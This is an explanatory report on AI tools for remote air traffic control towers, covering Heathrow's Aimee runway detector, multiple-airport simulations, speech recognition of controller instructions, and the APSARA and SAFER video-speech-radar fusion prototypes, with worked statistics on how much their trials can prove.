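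An alert that the last arrival has left also doesn't prove that the runway is empty, since a van may have driven onto another part of it. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *RA3274 Issue 6* lists ways to limit undetected incursions when pilots can see but the tower can't, including limited taxi routes, surface radar and stop-bars (rows of red lights at runway entrances). A civil airport using Aimee would still need such protections.

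The system can also make the opposite error and give no alert when the runway is clear. At today's wide spacing this matters little, because the controller can wait and confirm the exit by radar. But the system is meant to let NATS bring arrivals closer together, which would leave the controller about 22 seconds less to find out why no alert had come. The controller might then have to send the next aircraft around. Crews train for go-arounds, but each one adds work and wastes a landing slot. At 40 landings an hour, a system that missed one exit in a hundred would miss one every two and a half hours on average. Controllers might get used to clearing aircraft to land without the alert, and the missed alerts would then become a safety problem too. A firm rule to treat the runway as occupied when there is no alert would help, as would returning to wider spacing after repeated misses.

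Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If Aimee waited for 50 consecutive frames with no part of the aircraft over the strip, each alert would come two seconds later, a small part of the time saved. The wait would filter out brief mistakes, such as losing a tail in glare for half a second, but not lasting ones, such as missing a tail hidden behind another aircraft while both stand still.

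Shem Malmquist, a pilot and flight instructor quoted by Scientific American, warns that people who depend on automation lower their guard. Heathrow's controllers never had to rely on the alerts during the non-operational trial, so it can't show whether they would do the same.

### What 40,000 arrivals could prove

Even if Aimee made no false "clear" reports in the whole trial, the true rate of such reports could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have happened yet. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit for the rate in such cases.

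Let p be the chance of a false report on any one arrival. The chance of getting through one arrival without an error is 1 − p, and if arrivals are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a spotless record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

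For 40,000 arrivals the bound is 3/40,000, or about one false report in 13,000 arrivals. For 50,000 it is about one in 17,000. A single false report would raise the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of arrivals, or one in 8,400 for the smaller sample.

If there are 600 landings on each of the 15 to 20 days a year when the tower is in cloud, that makes 9,000 to 12,000 landings a year. At a rate of one in 13,000, there could be nearly one false report a year, and even a perfect trial could not rule that out.

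For an illustrative target of one error in a million arrivals (not a figure set by the CAA), the rule requires about three million arrivals without an error. At 600 arrivals a day, that would take nearly 14 years, or at least 250 years if only landings on cloudy days counted.

A safety case can rely on other checks as well as the detector. If those checks caught 99 of every 100 false reports, the bound from 40,000 perfect arrivals would fall to 0.75 in a million for a false report that got past all of them. This is a good argument for combining a modest trial with strong checks, but NATS would have to demonstrate the 99% separately. The checks would also have to fail independently of Aimee, which is doubtful because of the shared radar.

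The assumption that arrivals are independent is also too generous. Aircraft landing on the same wet morning share the same light, spray and dirty lenses, so if those conditions cause the network to make one error, they may cause more. For errors caused by weather, the number of separate spells of that weather therefore matters more than the number of aircraft. Twenty cloudy days without an error would give an upper bound of about 14% on the share of such days that contain one. Arrivals in better weather also provide some evidence about performance under low cloud, because cameras beneath it may record much the same scene as on an ordinary dull day, but they provide far less evidence about performance in fog.

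Changes to the equipment also weaken the inference. A replacement camera may handle contrast differently, and a camera at another exit views aircraft from an angle that the trial may not have covered. Forty thousand good results at one exit provide little evidence about performance at an exit where a parked aircraft can hide the tail. Engineers can find faults more effectively by staging such cases than by waiting for them, but the results can't be used to estimate how often errors would occur in normal service.

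### Why NATS freezes its models

Taylor told Future Airport, an industry magazine, that because the setting is safety-critical, NATS always deploys trained models that are "closed", meaning they can't keep learning in operation. Engineers may use last winter's recordings to train a model for the next winter, but they do so away from live traffic.

The statistics above help explain why the model is frozen. If it adjusted itself after every landing, p could change from day to day, and the trial results would apply to a version that no longer existed. A run of mislabelled examples could also make the model worse without anyone deciding to change it. Freezing gives the CAA a definite version to assess. It also lets investigators run the same version on the recorded video after an incident, provided they have also kept the radar data and settings.

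A frozen model can still become less accurate as the airport changes. New lighting, a new type of aircraft or a slightly shifted camera can produce images unlike those in the training data. NATS would need to monitor for this in service and decide how much accuracy the model can lose before controllers should stop using the alerts.

Freezing the model also doesn't settle how to handle the next update. Rueckert presents retraining on a growing body of operational data as a way to improve these systems, but each retrained model may have new errors. Engineers could run it on the recorded arrivals and find many new faults within days. Only recordings they had kept out of training and tuning would be a fair test, and even a perfect score on all 40,000 would again give a bound of only about one in 13,000.

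## One controller for several airports: the multiple remote tower simulations

In multiple mode, one controller watches two or three airports but can look closely at only one at a time. Providers have studied this arrangement mainly in simulators, with small groups of controllers and light traffic. Researchers have also tested software that might help, mostly speech recognition that fills in the flight strips and alerts that draw the controller's attention to an event.

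### The working position and the supervisor

The controller sits at a remote tower module, one person's set of screens, radios and controls. IFATCA's *Remote Tower Policy* (2024) describes the typical layout as panoramas stacked or placed side by side. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig built a simulator with three rows of monitors, one for each airport. Three radar screens stood below them, and a touch display on the desk showed the flight strips in one column per airport.

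A supervisor decides which controller gets which airports. In *Active supervision in a Remote Tower Center*, Friedrich, Timmermann and Jakobi (2022) assume that each module has one active controller and up to three airports. The supervisor gathers traffic data from all the airports, plans a distribution that keeps the load on each module down, and carries it out by splitting an airport off from one module and merging it into another. Suppose a controller has three quiet airports when a delayed charter flight and an air ambulance become due at the same time. The supervisor can move the airport expecting the charter to a colleague with little to do. In an interview with International Airport Review, Rainer Kaufhold presents such transfers as the way to keep workload balanced between positions.

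Providers can also adjust the traffic. IFATCA wants them to avoid simultaneous arrivals at different airports and takes three methods from EASA's guidance: planning ahead which airports to group, holding a flight at its departure airport, and slowing an arriving aircraft while another airport's runway is in use. The last two delay passengers at one airport because of traffic at another, which offsets part of the saving.

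The SESAR project PJ05-W2 developed planning tools for the supervisor. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project brought the concept to V3, the level of research maturity at which it is ready for industrialisation. A provider still needs its regulator's approval and a safety assessment for its own airports.

### How divided attention can fail

Two airports can need attention at the same time even when traffic is light. Suppose a controller has three airports with four movements an hour each, and every movement needs three minutes of close watching. Each airport needs attention for 12 minutes in the hour, a fifth of the time. If the timetables are unrelated, when a movement begins at one airport, the chance that the other two are both quiet is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so 36% of movements would begin while the controller was already busy with another airport. With two airports,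 the figure would be 20%. Good planning would reduce both figures, but delays on the day could raise them again.

During an overlap, the controller may miss something that only a person watching would notice, such as smoke from an aircraft or landing gear that has not extended. IFATCA also cites a case at Tulsa, Oklahoma, where a Boeing 757 freighter was cleared to land on runway 18L but landed on the parallel runway, 18R. American investigators listed the tower controller's failure to monitor the flight among the probable causes. The controller was handling only one airport, so the case is not evidence about multiple mode, but it illustrates why someone has to keep watching a landing aircraft.

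Controllers may also confuse one airport with another. IFATCA recommends the same equipment and procedures for every airport in a centre so that controllers have less to learn. But controllers in a conventional tower can tell where they are from the view and the desk, and uniform equipment removes some of those cues. *Investigating the Safety-Relevance of Limited Distinctive Features* (Meyer and Fricke, 2016) examines this problem and notes the new demands on attention and memory. Similar runway numbers, such as 03 at one airport and 05 at another, make a mix-up more likely. The same type of aircraft also looks bigger at one airport than at the other if the cameras are at different distances from the runway.

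The risk of missed calls depends on whether the airports' radio frequencies are separate or coupled. With separate frequencies, pilots hear only the traffic at their own airport, so two may call at the same moment and the controller may miss one of them. The controller can also select the wrong frequency and send a clearance to the wrong airport. Coupled frequencies let pilots hear the traffic at all the airports and wait for a gap, but they may act on a clearance meant for an aircraft elsewhere. IFATCA reports that SESAR's trials favoured coupling, and recommends adding the airport's name to clearances. In a DLR simulation of three airports, researchers asked ten controllers to say the name in every transmission, but they did so in only 1,529 of 2,427 (63%). Some of the omissions were probably in harmless farewells.

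Handing an airport to a colleague is itself risky, because the controller has to describe the traffic while still controlling it. IFATCA gives the example of an aircraft that can't lower its wheels. The controller has to coordinate with several agencies while flights continue at the other airports, and IFATCA wants the supervisor to isolate the emergency on a separate module. The simplest way is probably to move the quiet airports to a colleague and leave the emergency with the controller who already knows about it. That colleague must be rated for those airports and free to take them, so a centre needs some spare staff, which limits how much it can save.

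### Two airports in the Swedish simulator

The Swedish provider LFV tried to measure some of these hazards. *An Empiric Approach to Risk Assessment of Human Error* (Meyer, Peukert and colleagues, 2019) argues that safety workshops rely on experts' personal experience and need evidence from simulations. In the simulations, a car or a moose appeared on the runway, or a light aircraft entered the control zone without permission. Controllers also had to find a helicopter behind them, press an emergency button, and answer questions about wind, braking conditions and aircraft positions.

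The researchers compared each controller's reaction times in the two modes:

ΔRT = RT(multiple) − RT(single)

A positive value means that the controller responded more slowly with two airports. Meyer and colleagues considered only an unchanged response time reassuring. They took a slower response as a sign that the controller was coping with uncertainty or deficiencies, and a faster one as a sign that the controller felt challenged.

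The team ran the tests in December 2017 and September 2018. Controllers found multiple mode stressful and reported more visual scanning and mental effort, although their workload ratings did not differ significantly between modes. They thought the limited field of view prevented them from keeping aircraft apart by eye. Meyer and colleagues noted that the controllers lacked training and that the working methods were designed for a single airport, so some of the strain may have come from inexperience.

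The tests with obstacles worked less well. Controllers considered it unrealistic for a car or moose to appear without notice, and they sometimes failed to respond as the test required. This is a serious weakness, because a controller looking at another airport might miss an unexpected obstacle.

Meyer and Peukert (2020), in *Multi Remote Tower Validation*, report 63 runs at Sundsvall in May and June 2019. Six controllers qualified for both Sundsvall and Örnsköldsvik worked the airports separately and together. When they worked both together, their average workload rose from 1 ("under-utilized") to 2 ("relaxed") on a five-point scale. They were also less bored and did better on a test of alertness. But they were slower on safety-critical tasks and double-checked the wind and the air pressure that pilots need to set their altimeters. Meyer and Peukert attribute this to an unfamiliar working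 environment, in which the controllers gave up speed for accuracy.

Double-checking is sensible when a controller could give a pilot the air pressure for the wrong airport. It takes time, but the controllers had plenty in these scenarios. Each two-airport run had six scheduled flights, one light aircraft and one ground vehicle in 80 minutes, or one every ten minutes. The controllers rated all situations as manageable, including simultaneous movements. This supports multiple mode at that level of traffic but gives little indication of how much more traffic a controller could handle. In a German simulation published in 2019, controllers found the work harder as simultaneous movements increased, but they did not see any situation as a threat to safety.

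### Speech recognition at three airports

A controller handling three airports has to keep three columns of flight strips up to date. In PJ05-W2 exercises in Norway, Germany and Italy, software filled in tower displays from the controller's speech. The German exercise took place in DLR's three-airport simulator in February and March 2022. Five Lithuanian and five Austrian controllers each worked for an hour with speech recognition and an hour without it, and half of them started with speech recognition. Each hour included 23 flights, three ground vehicles, and either a bird strike or a sick passenger.

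The software used radar and flight plans to narrow down the possible callsigns, which improved recognition considerably. At a word error rate of 10%, a five-word callsign would be recognised correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if the errors were independent. In the supported runs the word error rate was 9.8%, yet the software recognised 94.2% of callsigns and got 2.4% wrong. It recognised 82.9% of "commands", which included greetings and weather information as well as clearances, and got 6.6% wrong.

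When the software recognised an instruction, it highlighted the callsign and turned an icon on the strip dark green. If the controller did nothing for ten seconds, the software accepted the entry. In the runs without speech recognition, controllers ticked the icons with an electronic pen. Speech recognition therefore changed their task from making entries to checking them. Its apparent effect on workload depended on the measure used.

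| Measure | Without speech recognition | With speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after the run, 0–100 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Workload rating every five minutes, 1–5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Time to sort a pack of cards as a second task | 395 seconds | 364 seconds |
| Acceptance rating after the run, 1–10 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The rise in the NASA-TLX score was statistically significant, but the differences in card sorting and in the five-minute ratings were not. The evidence that controllers felt more burdened is therefore stronger than the evidence, from faster card sorting, that speech recognition freed their attention.

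The checking may explain some of this. Several controllers said it slowed them down, because they normally tick the strip while speaking, and two said that correcting a missed instruction took double the effort. Poor recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the entire rise in the NASA-TLX score came from the Lithuanians, and the software recognised 88% of their commands but only 78% of the Austrians'. Controllers also mentioned a tendency to rely too much on the software when it worked well.

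The simulated weather was good and no airport changed its runway direction. No controller ordered a go-around or told a pilot to abandon a take-off, so the trial did not test recognition of the most urgent instructions.

These recognition rates are now out of date. Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues (2025), in *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding*, describe how to adapt the software to a new simulation by collecting local speech, adjusting the models and checking the output by hand. Their paper in *Simulation Notes Europe* reports that word and callsign errors fell by a factor of three in a multiple remote tower case study. It also reports a reduction of roughly 20% in controllers' workload and describes the technology as about to enter operations.

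### A wrong callsign on the strip

Suppose one controller is serving two airports, with Nordic 421 at the holding point of one and Nordic 491 at the holding point of the other. The controller tells Nordic 421 to line up on runway 12, but the software transcribes the callsign as "four nine one". Checking radar and flight plans doesn't reveal the mistake, because both aircraft are in position to line up. The software marks the strip for 491 as lining up and accepts the entry ten seconds later. Nordic 421 rolls onto the runway while its strip still shows it at the holding point.

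The pilot reads back, "Lining up runway one two, Nordic four two one." This matches what the controller said, so it sounds correct. Readback catches misunderstandings between the controller and the pilot, and there was none here. The readback would help only if the controller looked at the strips while listening and noticed that the wrong one had changed. If the controller had said the wrong callsign, readback would be a much better check, because the wrong pilot would answer.

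The controller would also catch the error by glancing at the display within ten seconds. But if a pilot at another airport calls during that time, the controller may look away, and the accepted entry then has the same colour as one made by hand. The next chance to catch the error comes when another pilot wants to land on runway 12. A controller who relies on the strips may think the runway is free, but scanning the panorama should reveal Nordic 421 on it, unless fog or a frozen picture hides the aircraft. The crew on the runway may also hear the landing clearance and speak up.

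A wrong runway can be easier to catch. If the software transcribes "zero three" at an airport whose only runway is 05/23, a simple rule can reject the entry. The rule can't help if the software confuses "left" with "right" at an airport with parallel runways, because both are valid.

Controllers in the 2022 trial made about 120 transmissions an hour. At an error rate of 2.4% per transmission, the software would get about three callsigns an hour wrong. If controllers corrected nine out of ten, one error would remain about every three and a half hours. With a third as many errors, one would remain about every ten hours. Most of the remaining errors would probably be harmless, but designers could require the controller to confirm any entry that puts an aircraft on a runway or removes it from one.

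The software could also transcribe the pilot's readback and compare it with the clearance, which CORDIS lists as a future development. In this example, it would find 491 in one and 421 in the other, and could prompt the controller to check. The comparison would fail if the software made the same error in transcribing both transmissions.

### Alerts by sound and vibration

Alerts might help with events the controller hasn't noticed. Aricò, Reynal and colleagues (2019) tested them with 16 professional controllers in a simulated remote tower, in *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation*. The controllers handled only one airport, Muret in southern France, so the study bears on multiple mode indirectly. Each worked through two ten-minute scenarios, one with alerts and one without. When an aircraft moved without permission, a tone sounded from its direction until the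 controller turned their head towards it. When an aircraft entered the runway in front of an arrival, the controller's seat also vibrated.

The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). They calibrated a workload index for each controller by comparing an easy scenario with two aircraft and a hard one with eight. In the main test, the average index was 0.004 without alerts and 0.1 with them, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.04). NASA-TLX scores hardly changed, at 39 without alerts and 42 with them (p = 0.28).

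An expert observer also rated the controllers' workload. Aricò and colleagues write that these ratings were higher with alerts, but their text gives 70 with alerts and 79 without. The two numbers may be swapped, and until that is clear the ratings can't settle the disagreement. The controllers' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, also rose slightly (p = 0.049). In a study with this many comparisons, one or two results just below 0.05 could occur by chance.

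Aricò and colleagues interpret the higher EEG index as useful engagement, because reaction times improved. With alerts, the average fell from 41 to 20 (apparently seconds) for runway incursions and from 58 to 10 for unauthorised movements. However, the timer without alerts ran until the controller had dealt with the situation, for example by ordering a go-around, while the timer with alerts stopped when the controller's head turned towards the event. Turning one's head is quicker than resolving a conflict, so these figures can't show how much time the alerts saved. The higher index could also mean that the alerts were distracting, which they acknowledge.

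In the speech trial, the questionnaire showed more workload than the measures taken during the run, whereas at Muret the EEG index rose and the questionnaire scores barely changed. A provider using only one measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, depending on which measure it chose. It would be more informative to compare whether real hazards are detected and resolved safely.

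### Training for a remote centre

Controllers need conversion training before moving from a conventional tower to a remote one. Metz, Hagl and Jakobi (2026), in *From Tower to Center*, followed 13 people who were preparing to work at the Lower Saxony centre in Braunschweig. Eight were controllers for Braunschweig airport. The other five were Emden flight information officers, who give pilots information but do not issue clearances. Each trained for one airport, in four simulator runs of 45 minutes followed by a one-hour exam.

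All 13 passed. On a scale from 0 to 6, the controllers' average rating of their situational awareness (how well they could follow what was happening) rose from 4.42 in the first run to 5.04 in the exam, and their trust in the system rose from 3.04 to 3.46. The information officers' awareness rose from 4.27 to 5.50 and their trust from 4.83 to 5.30. None of these increases was statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such small groups.

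The officers trusted the system significantly more than the controllers did in the exam. Metz and colleagues suggest this was because the officers had less responsibility and, having come straight from the academy, no experience of a conventional tower to compare it with. The ratings don't show whether either group's trust was calibrated, because that would require comparing their reliance on the system with its reliability. The study also didn't compare the trainees' performance with their work in a conventional tower, so it can't confirm that they handled traffic as well as they would there.

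Controllers in multiple mode would need to learn each airport and then practise handling them together. IFATCA wants them to gain enough experience of each airport in single mode first.

### The objections and the first operations

IFATCA's 2024 paper proposed new wording for its policy but kept its opposition. The draft justifies this by citing a lack of studies on matters such as controllers' awareness, radio confusion, suitable combinations of airports and system failures. Providers can study these questions, which makes the objection easier to answer. IFATCA was also concerned that a flat refusal might exclude it from discussions of the concept. The draft mentions pilots' concerns without specifying them, though coupled frequencies are one obvious way pilots could be confused. IFATCA also points out that if a centre fails, all its airports could lose service at once.

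Supporters reply mainly with evidence about workload. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Small airports benefit from multiple remote tower services* cites four real-time simulations and one shadow-mode trial, in which controllers follow live traffic without controlling it. CORDIS's *Remote airport tower concept proven and ready for deployment* reports that workload was neither too high nor too low when one officer served up to three airfields. SESAR found that total traffic and complexity generally affected workload more than the number of airports did.

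This answer is fair for light traffic, but it doesn't settle how often rare events would coincide or whether controllers would cope. Short simulations contain few such events, and participants expect something to go wrong. *Agent-based Safety Modelling and Simulation of Controlling Two Airports*, a master's thesis about Shannon and Cork, instead uses a computer model of the people and equipment. A model can cover far more cases than a group of controllers can, but its results depend on assumptions about how people behave.

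A centre can also avoid the problem by staying in single mode. Reason Foundation's *Advancing remote air traffic control tower deployment in the United States* describes centres where controllers may hold certificates for several airports but work only one at a time, which makes it easy to hand an airport to a colleague.

Norway has gone further, with live trials. *Remote tower for two low-density airports* (SESAR Joint Undertaking) describes an early trial in which one person at Bodø provided flight information to Røst airport and Værøy heliport simultaneously. Both had very little traffic. In February 2026 the Norwegian operator Avinor began trial operations at its Bodø centre in which one flight information officer can manage more than one airport from the same workstation. In the announcement, reposted by British Aviation Group (2026), Avinor's head of air navigation services, Jan Gunnar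 Pedersen, promised more flexibility and better contingency arrangements "without compromising safety". That was the provider's own judgement at the start of the trial, and records of missed calls, mix-ups and handovers since then would be better evidence. Such records would still only partly answer IFATCA's objections, because flight information officers do not clear aircraft to take off or land.

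## Combining video, speech and radar: the APSARA and SAFER prototypes

A controller who suspects that a van is on the runway can check the picture, the radar display and the radio. The tools covered so far, such as Heathrow's Aimee and the speech recogniser in DLR's simulator, rely mainly on one of these sources. Two research projects aimed to combine them more fully. The EU's TRUSTY project built APSARA, a prototype that analyses video and radio speech, and Austria's SAFER project set out to add radar and flight plans. TRUSTY's published tests of the software are very small and cover video and speech separately, and SAFER has published hardly any results.

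### How APSARA works

TRUSTY ran from September 2023 to February 2026, according to SESAR JU's *TRUSTY*. Mälardalen University in Sweden worked on it with the French civil aviation university ENAC, Sapienza University of Rome and the company Deep Blue. The APSARA (AI-Powered Situational Awareness for Remote Airfields) prototype has low technological readiness, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results.

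Ahmed, Barua and colleagues describe the design in *A Multimodal Approach for Enhancing Decision Support in Remote Digital Tower*, a conference paper from October 2025. One software pipeline processes video and another processes speech, and their outputs appear together only on the controller's screen.

The video chain starts with YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary object detector. A user can type in "truck" or "aeroplane" and the model will draw a box around anything in each frame that fits the word. It can do this because its developers trained it on a large collection of pictures matched with text, whereas a conventional detector can find only the kinds of object labelled in its training images. An open vocabulary suits an airport project, because few recordings from remote towers are public and labelling them takes a long time. The model also converts the word list into numbers once, before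 the video starts, which leaves less to compute for each frame.

Hand-written rules then decide which boxes to show and in what colour. For each detected object, the software checks that its class is on an approved list, that its score is high enough, and that it lies within a marked region of the picture, such as the runway or the taxiway. Other rules consider how long an object has been there. The paper gives these examples, among others:

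| Event | Red box | Green box |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stopped on the runway | It has been still for at least a set number of seconds | It is moving, has stopped only briefly, or is at the runway's edge |
| Vehicle, animal or person on the runway while an aircraft wants to take off or land | It is on the runway, moving or still | It has left the runway by a safety margin |
| Birds or drones | They are at the start of the runway | They are away from it or high in the sky |
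| Smoke or fire | Smoke near the runway reduces visibility, or an aircraft is on fire | The smoke is beyond a set distance |

This part of APSARA is transparent, since a safety assessor can read the rules and look for gaps. One gap is that the vehicle rule depends on whether an aircraft is about to use the runway, which the system may not be able to detect. The cameras can show an aircraft at the holding point, but one two miles out may be too small to detect reliably, and the published design has no radar or flight-plan input. Ahmed and colleagues also list "environmental constraints", which appear to mean that the software disregards detections in conditions such as low light. That would reduce false alarms at dusk but also disable the tool when controllers can see least.

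The speech chain begins with WhisperATC, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper further trained on air traffic recordings, which transcribes pilots' radio messages. Google's language model BERT then labels each transcript as high or low risk, helped by a step that picks out callsigns, altitudes and events such as an engine failure. Because recordings of emergencies at remote towers are rare, the team used a large language model to write synthetic training messages, which aviation experts and a controller checked.

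Two further programs, LIME and SHAP, estimate which words led to the label. LIME makes many copies of a message with random words removed, runs each copy through the classifier, and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose the high-risk score for a message is 0.1 without the words "wind" and "shear", 0.2 with "wind" alone, 0.6 with "shear" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "wind" raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, an average of 0.2. Adding "shear" raises it by 0.5 or 0.7, an average of 0.6. The two averages add up to the total rise of 0.8. Because "shear" contributes more, the screen could highlight it more strongly than "wind".

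These highlights show only how words in the transcript affected the label. If the recogniser transcribes a pilot's "wind shear" as "wind here", SHAP will faithfully explain how BERT labelled the wrong text. A controller who heard the call might notice the error, but one listening to another airport might not.

### A van enters the runway

Suppose a maintenance van crosses the holding line while Nordic 421 is two miles from landing. If everything works, APSARA would handle the event roughly like this:

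1. YOLO-World draws a box around the van, with the label "truck" and a score of 0.81.
2. The software confirms that trucks are on the approved list, that 0.81 is above the minimum score, and that the box is inside the runway region.
3. If the software has also detected the arriving aircraft, the vehicle rule turns the van's box red, and possibly the aircraft's too.
4. The controller sees the red box, checks the picture and sends Nordic 421 around.
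5. If the crew have seen the van as well and report it, WhisperATC transcribes the call, BERT labels it high risk, and the screen highlights words such as "vehicle" and "runway".

The second step is difficult because the regions are drawn on a flat picture. Depending on the camera's position, a tall truck waiting at the near holding line or a van on a service road beyond the runway may overlap the runway region. Engineers can reduce this problem by converting the object's position in the picture into a position on the ground. SINTEF's *Digital technologies for tower* describes work that links video tracking to a 3D model so that detected objects appear on a map.

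If YOLO-World fails to detect a van on the runway, the vehicle rule never applies, and the arriving aircraft may keep its green box. The controller would then see a sign of safety while the runway was occupied, which may do more harm than the missing box around the van alone. Showing only red boxes would avoid this, but controllers would lose a way of checking that the detector was working.

The rules also can't distinguish an intruder from a van that has permission to inspect the runway. Ahmed and colleagues say the system compares the video with radio communications to flag unauthorised vehicles. To do that, the software would have to recognise the clearance, extract the vehicle's callsign and match it to a box in the picture. Their paper reports no test of any of these steps, and the speech chain they did test was designed for pilots' messages.

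### One video and eight messages

The highest score in the paper is the video detector's mean average precision of 98.29%. A detection usually counts as correct if its intersection over union reaches a set threshold. This measure is the area shared by the detected box and a box drawn by a person, divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally tall, but one is 20 pixels to the side of the other, the shared area is 80/120 of the total, a score of 0.67. That would pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail one of 0.75. Mean average precision combines results at several thresholds into one figure.

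The detector's precision was 98.4% and its recall 98.6% at a threshold of 0.5, but both fell to about 95% at 0.75. Some boxes were therefore in roughly the right place but fitted the object poorly, which matters when a rule depends on whether an object has crossed a line.

The bigger problem is that the test used a single video. It contained 992 boxes around trucks and 1,084 around aeroplanes, but a vehicle gets a new box in every frame. At 25 frames a second, one aeroplane would produce 1,084 boxes in about 43 seconds, so the video may have shown only one truck and one aeroplane. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so a detector that finds the truck in one frame will usually find it in the next. The result shows that a general-purpose detector can follow a truck and an aeroplane through one recording, but it gives almost no evidence of what share of runway intrusions the detector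 would catch.

The videos and audio were also staged. The team devised them in sessions with controllers, and aviation experts then checked them. The team claims accurate detection in poor light and bad weather but leaves fog, night and glare to future work.

WhisperATC's word error rate was 25.67%, or about one error for every four words. The recogniser in DLR's three-airport trial had a rate of 9.8%, but it transcribed controllers in a quiet simulator, and pilots' transmissions tend to be noisier. If every word had an independent 25.67% chance of being wrong, a two-word phrase such as "engine failure" would be transcribed correctly only 55% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues consider the rate acceptable for noisy radio, but they don't report how many errors affected critical words.

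For the risk classifier, the team selected 38 transcripts, trained BERT on 30 and tested it on the other eight. Six of the eight were high risk, and BERT caught five of them. It also labelled one of the two low-risk transcripts as high risk. Precision and recall were both 83.33%, and accuracy was 75%. A program that labelled every transcript high risk would have had the same accuracy and caught all six, so this test doesn't show that BERT had learned to distinguish high-risk from low-risk transcripts.

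An exact confidence interval shows how little five out of six reveals about recall. Let r be the true recall, and assume that the messages are independent. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of r at which a result of five or six catches would occur only 2.5% of the time:

6r⁵(1 − r) + r⁶ = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 0.36

The upper end is the value at which a result of five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

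1 − r⁶ = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 0.996

The true recall could therefore plausibly be from about 36% to 99.6%. If BERT had caught 500 out of 600, the estimate would still be 83.33%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 80% to 86%. Even that interval would account only for chance, not for the difference between messages that experts wrote in advance and what a frightened pilot says over a bad radio.

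Ahmed and colleagues evaluated video and speech separately, so their results can't show whether combining them detects more than either source alone. They suggest late fusion, explained below, as a possible improvement. The CORDIS summary describes APSARA as giving controllers a unified output, so the team may have integrated the sources further by the end of the project, but the summary includes no measurements. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes tests of trust and explanation with 17 controllers that March.

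The project's expectations are nevertheless fairly modest. CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI gives remote digital towers a boost* foresees a phased introduction, starting at smaller airports. That would expose less traffic to an error, but smaller airports also have fewer intrusions, which makes it harder to measure how often the system misses one.

### SAFER's plans and its missing figures

SAFER was more ambitious than APSARA about inputs. The Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) project record, *SAFER*, lists it as completed, with dates of November 2022 to October 2025. Frequentis, which designed the tower system at Bartow, led the project. According to a launch announcement reposted in ATC Network's *FREQUENTIS leads artificial intelligence research project to enhance remote digital tower safety*, the Austrian Institute of Technology would develop the AI, Graz University of Technology would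 handle the graphics and computer vision, and Vienna Airport would provide data and realistic use cases.

The partners wrote in the project record that object indication in the tools then available was "far from reliable and accurate to be used for safety-critical decisions". This assessment is worth taking seriously because a supplier of such tools led the project, although the partners may have chosen the wording to make the case for funding, and it doesn't refer to any particular airport.

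The SAFER partners wanted to detect and track objects in video, especially small ones far from the tower, with help from radar, flight plans and radio speech. They also wanted to reduce the work of labelling training data. They planned to compare their methods with conventional data fusion in safety nets, which warn of imminent danger after normal control has failed.

Combining several inputs can reduce the work of labelling training video before a system is in use. A person might need hours to draw boxes around every aircraft in a long recording. But if radar gives an aircraft's position and engineers have calibrated the camera, software can calculate where the aircraft should appear and draw a provisional box. The flight plan supplies the aircraft type, and a person then needs only to correct the boxes. FFG doesn't say whether SAFER used this method. However, an object without a radar track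 gets no automatic box, so unless somebody adds one, training will treat a van without a transponder as background.

Few SAFER results are public. In an undated press release, *Successful pilot project with Responsible Annotation Services*, Frequentis says the new model "significantly outperformed comparable approaches", but gives no figures and doesn't identify the approaches. The release also mentions a manual for consistent labelling, produced with an Austrian start-up that employs a neurodiverse team. It describes the project as complete after three months, which probably refers to the start-up's part, because FFG lists SAFER as a 36-month project. Graz University of Technology's *SAFER* page names the partners and the funding but lists no publications, and no technical paper with the project's measurements appears to be public.

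Frequentis may well have detailed results that it prefers to keep from competitors. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the improvement came from adding radar and speech or from better labels and a newer video model. The planned comparison with conventional fusion would be the most useful result to publish, because it addresses whether learned fusion is worth the extra difficulty of assuring its safety.

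### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, one model receives data from several sources, or numerical features extracted from them, before any detector has made a decision. Suppose a distant grey smudge gets a video score of 0.4, below the minimum of 0.5, and a faint radar return comes from the same spot. Separate detectors might discard both. A model that receives them together can learn that a smudge and a faint return in the same place usually mean a real object. This should help most with the small, distant objects that SAFER was concerned with.

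But early fusion needs training examples in which all the inputs are present, synchronised and correctly labelled, and these are scarce. It also makes faults harder to trace. If the model misses a van, engineers may struggle to tell whether the picture, the radar or the way the model combined them was responsible. Replacing a camera could require retraining and retesting the whole model.

In late fusion, each source has its own detector, and a separate step combines their outputs. Ahmed and colleagues suggest weighting video and speech differently according to context. As an illustration, the combined score might be 70% video and 30% speech in good weather, with an alert above 0.5. If video gives 0.9 and speech gives 0.2, the combined score is 0.69 and the controller gets an alert. In fog, video might give 0.1 while a pilot's report gives 0.9. With the same weights, the score is 0.34 and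 there is no alert. If the software reverses the weights in fog, the score is 0.66 and the controller gets an alert.

The calculation works only if the software can detect fog and doesn't count silence as evidence. When nobody has spoken, the speech score is zero because there was nothing to analyse, and including it in the average would wrongly lower the score for a van that is clearly visible on the video. The software therefore has to distinguish a source that had no input from one that detected nothing, and leave only the first out of the average.

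A simpler kind of late fusion alerts the controller if either detector finds something. This catches the most events but passes on the false alarms of both detectors. If each raised two a day, the controller would get nearly four. Requiring both to agree would remove most false alarms, but if each missed 5% of events independently, the pair would miss 9.75%, because a miss by either would block the alert. For a runway intrusion, alerting on either detection is usually better if false alarms stay rare enough for controllers to keep responding.

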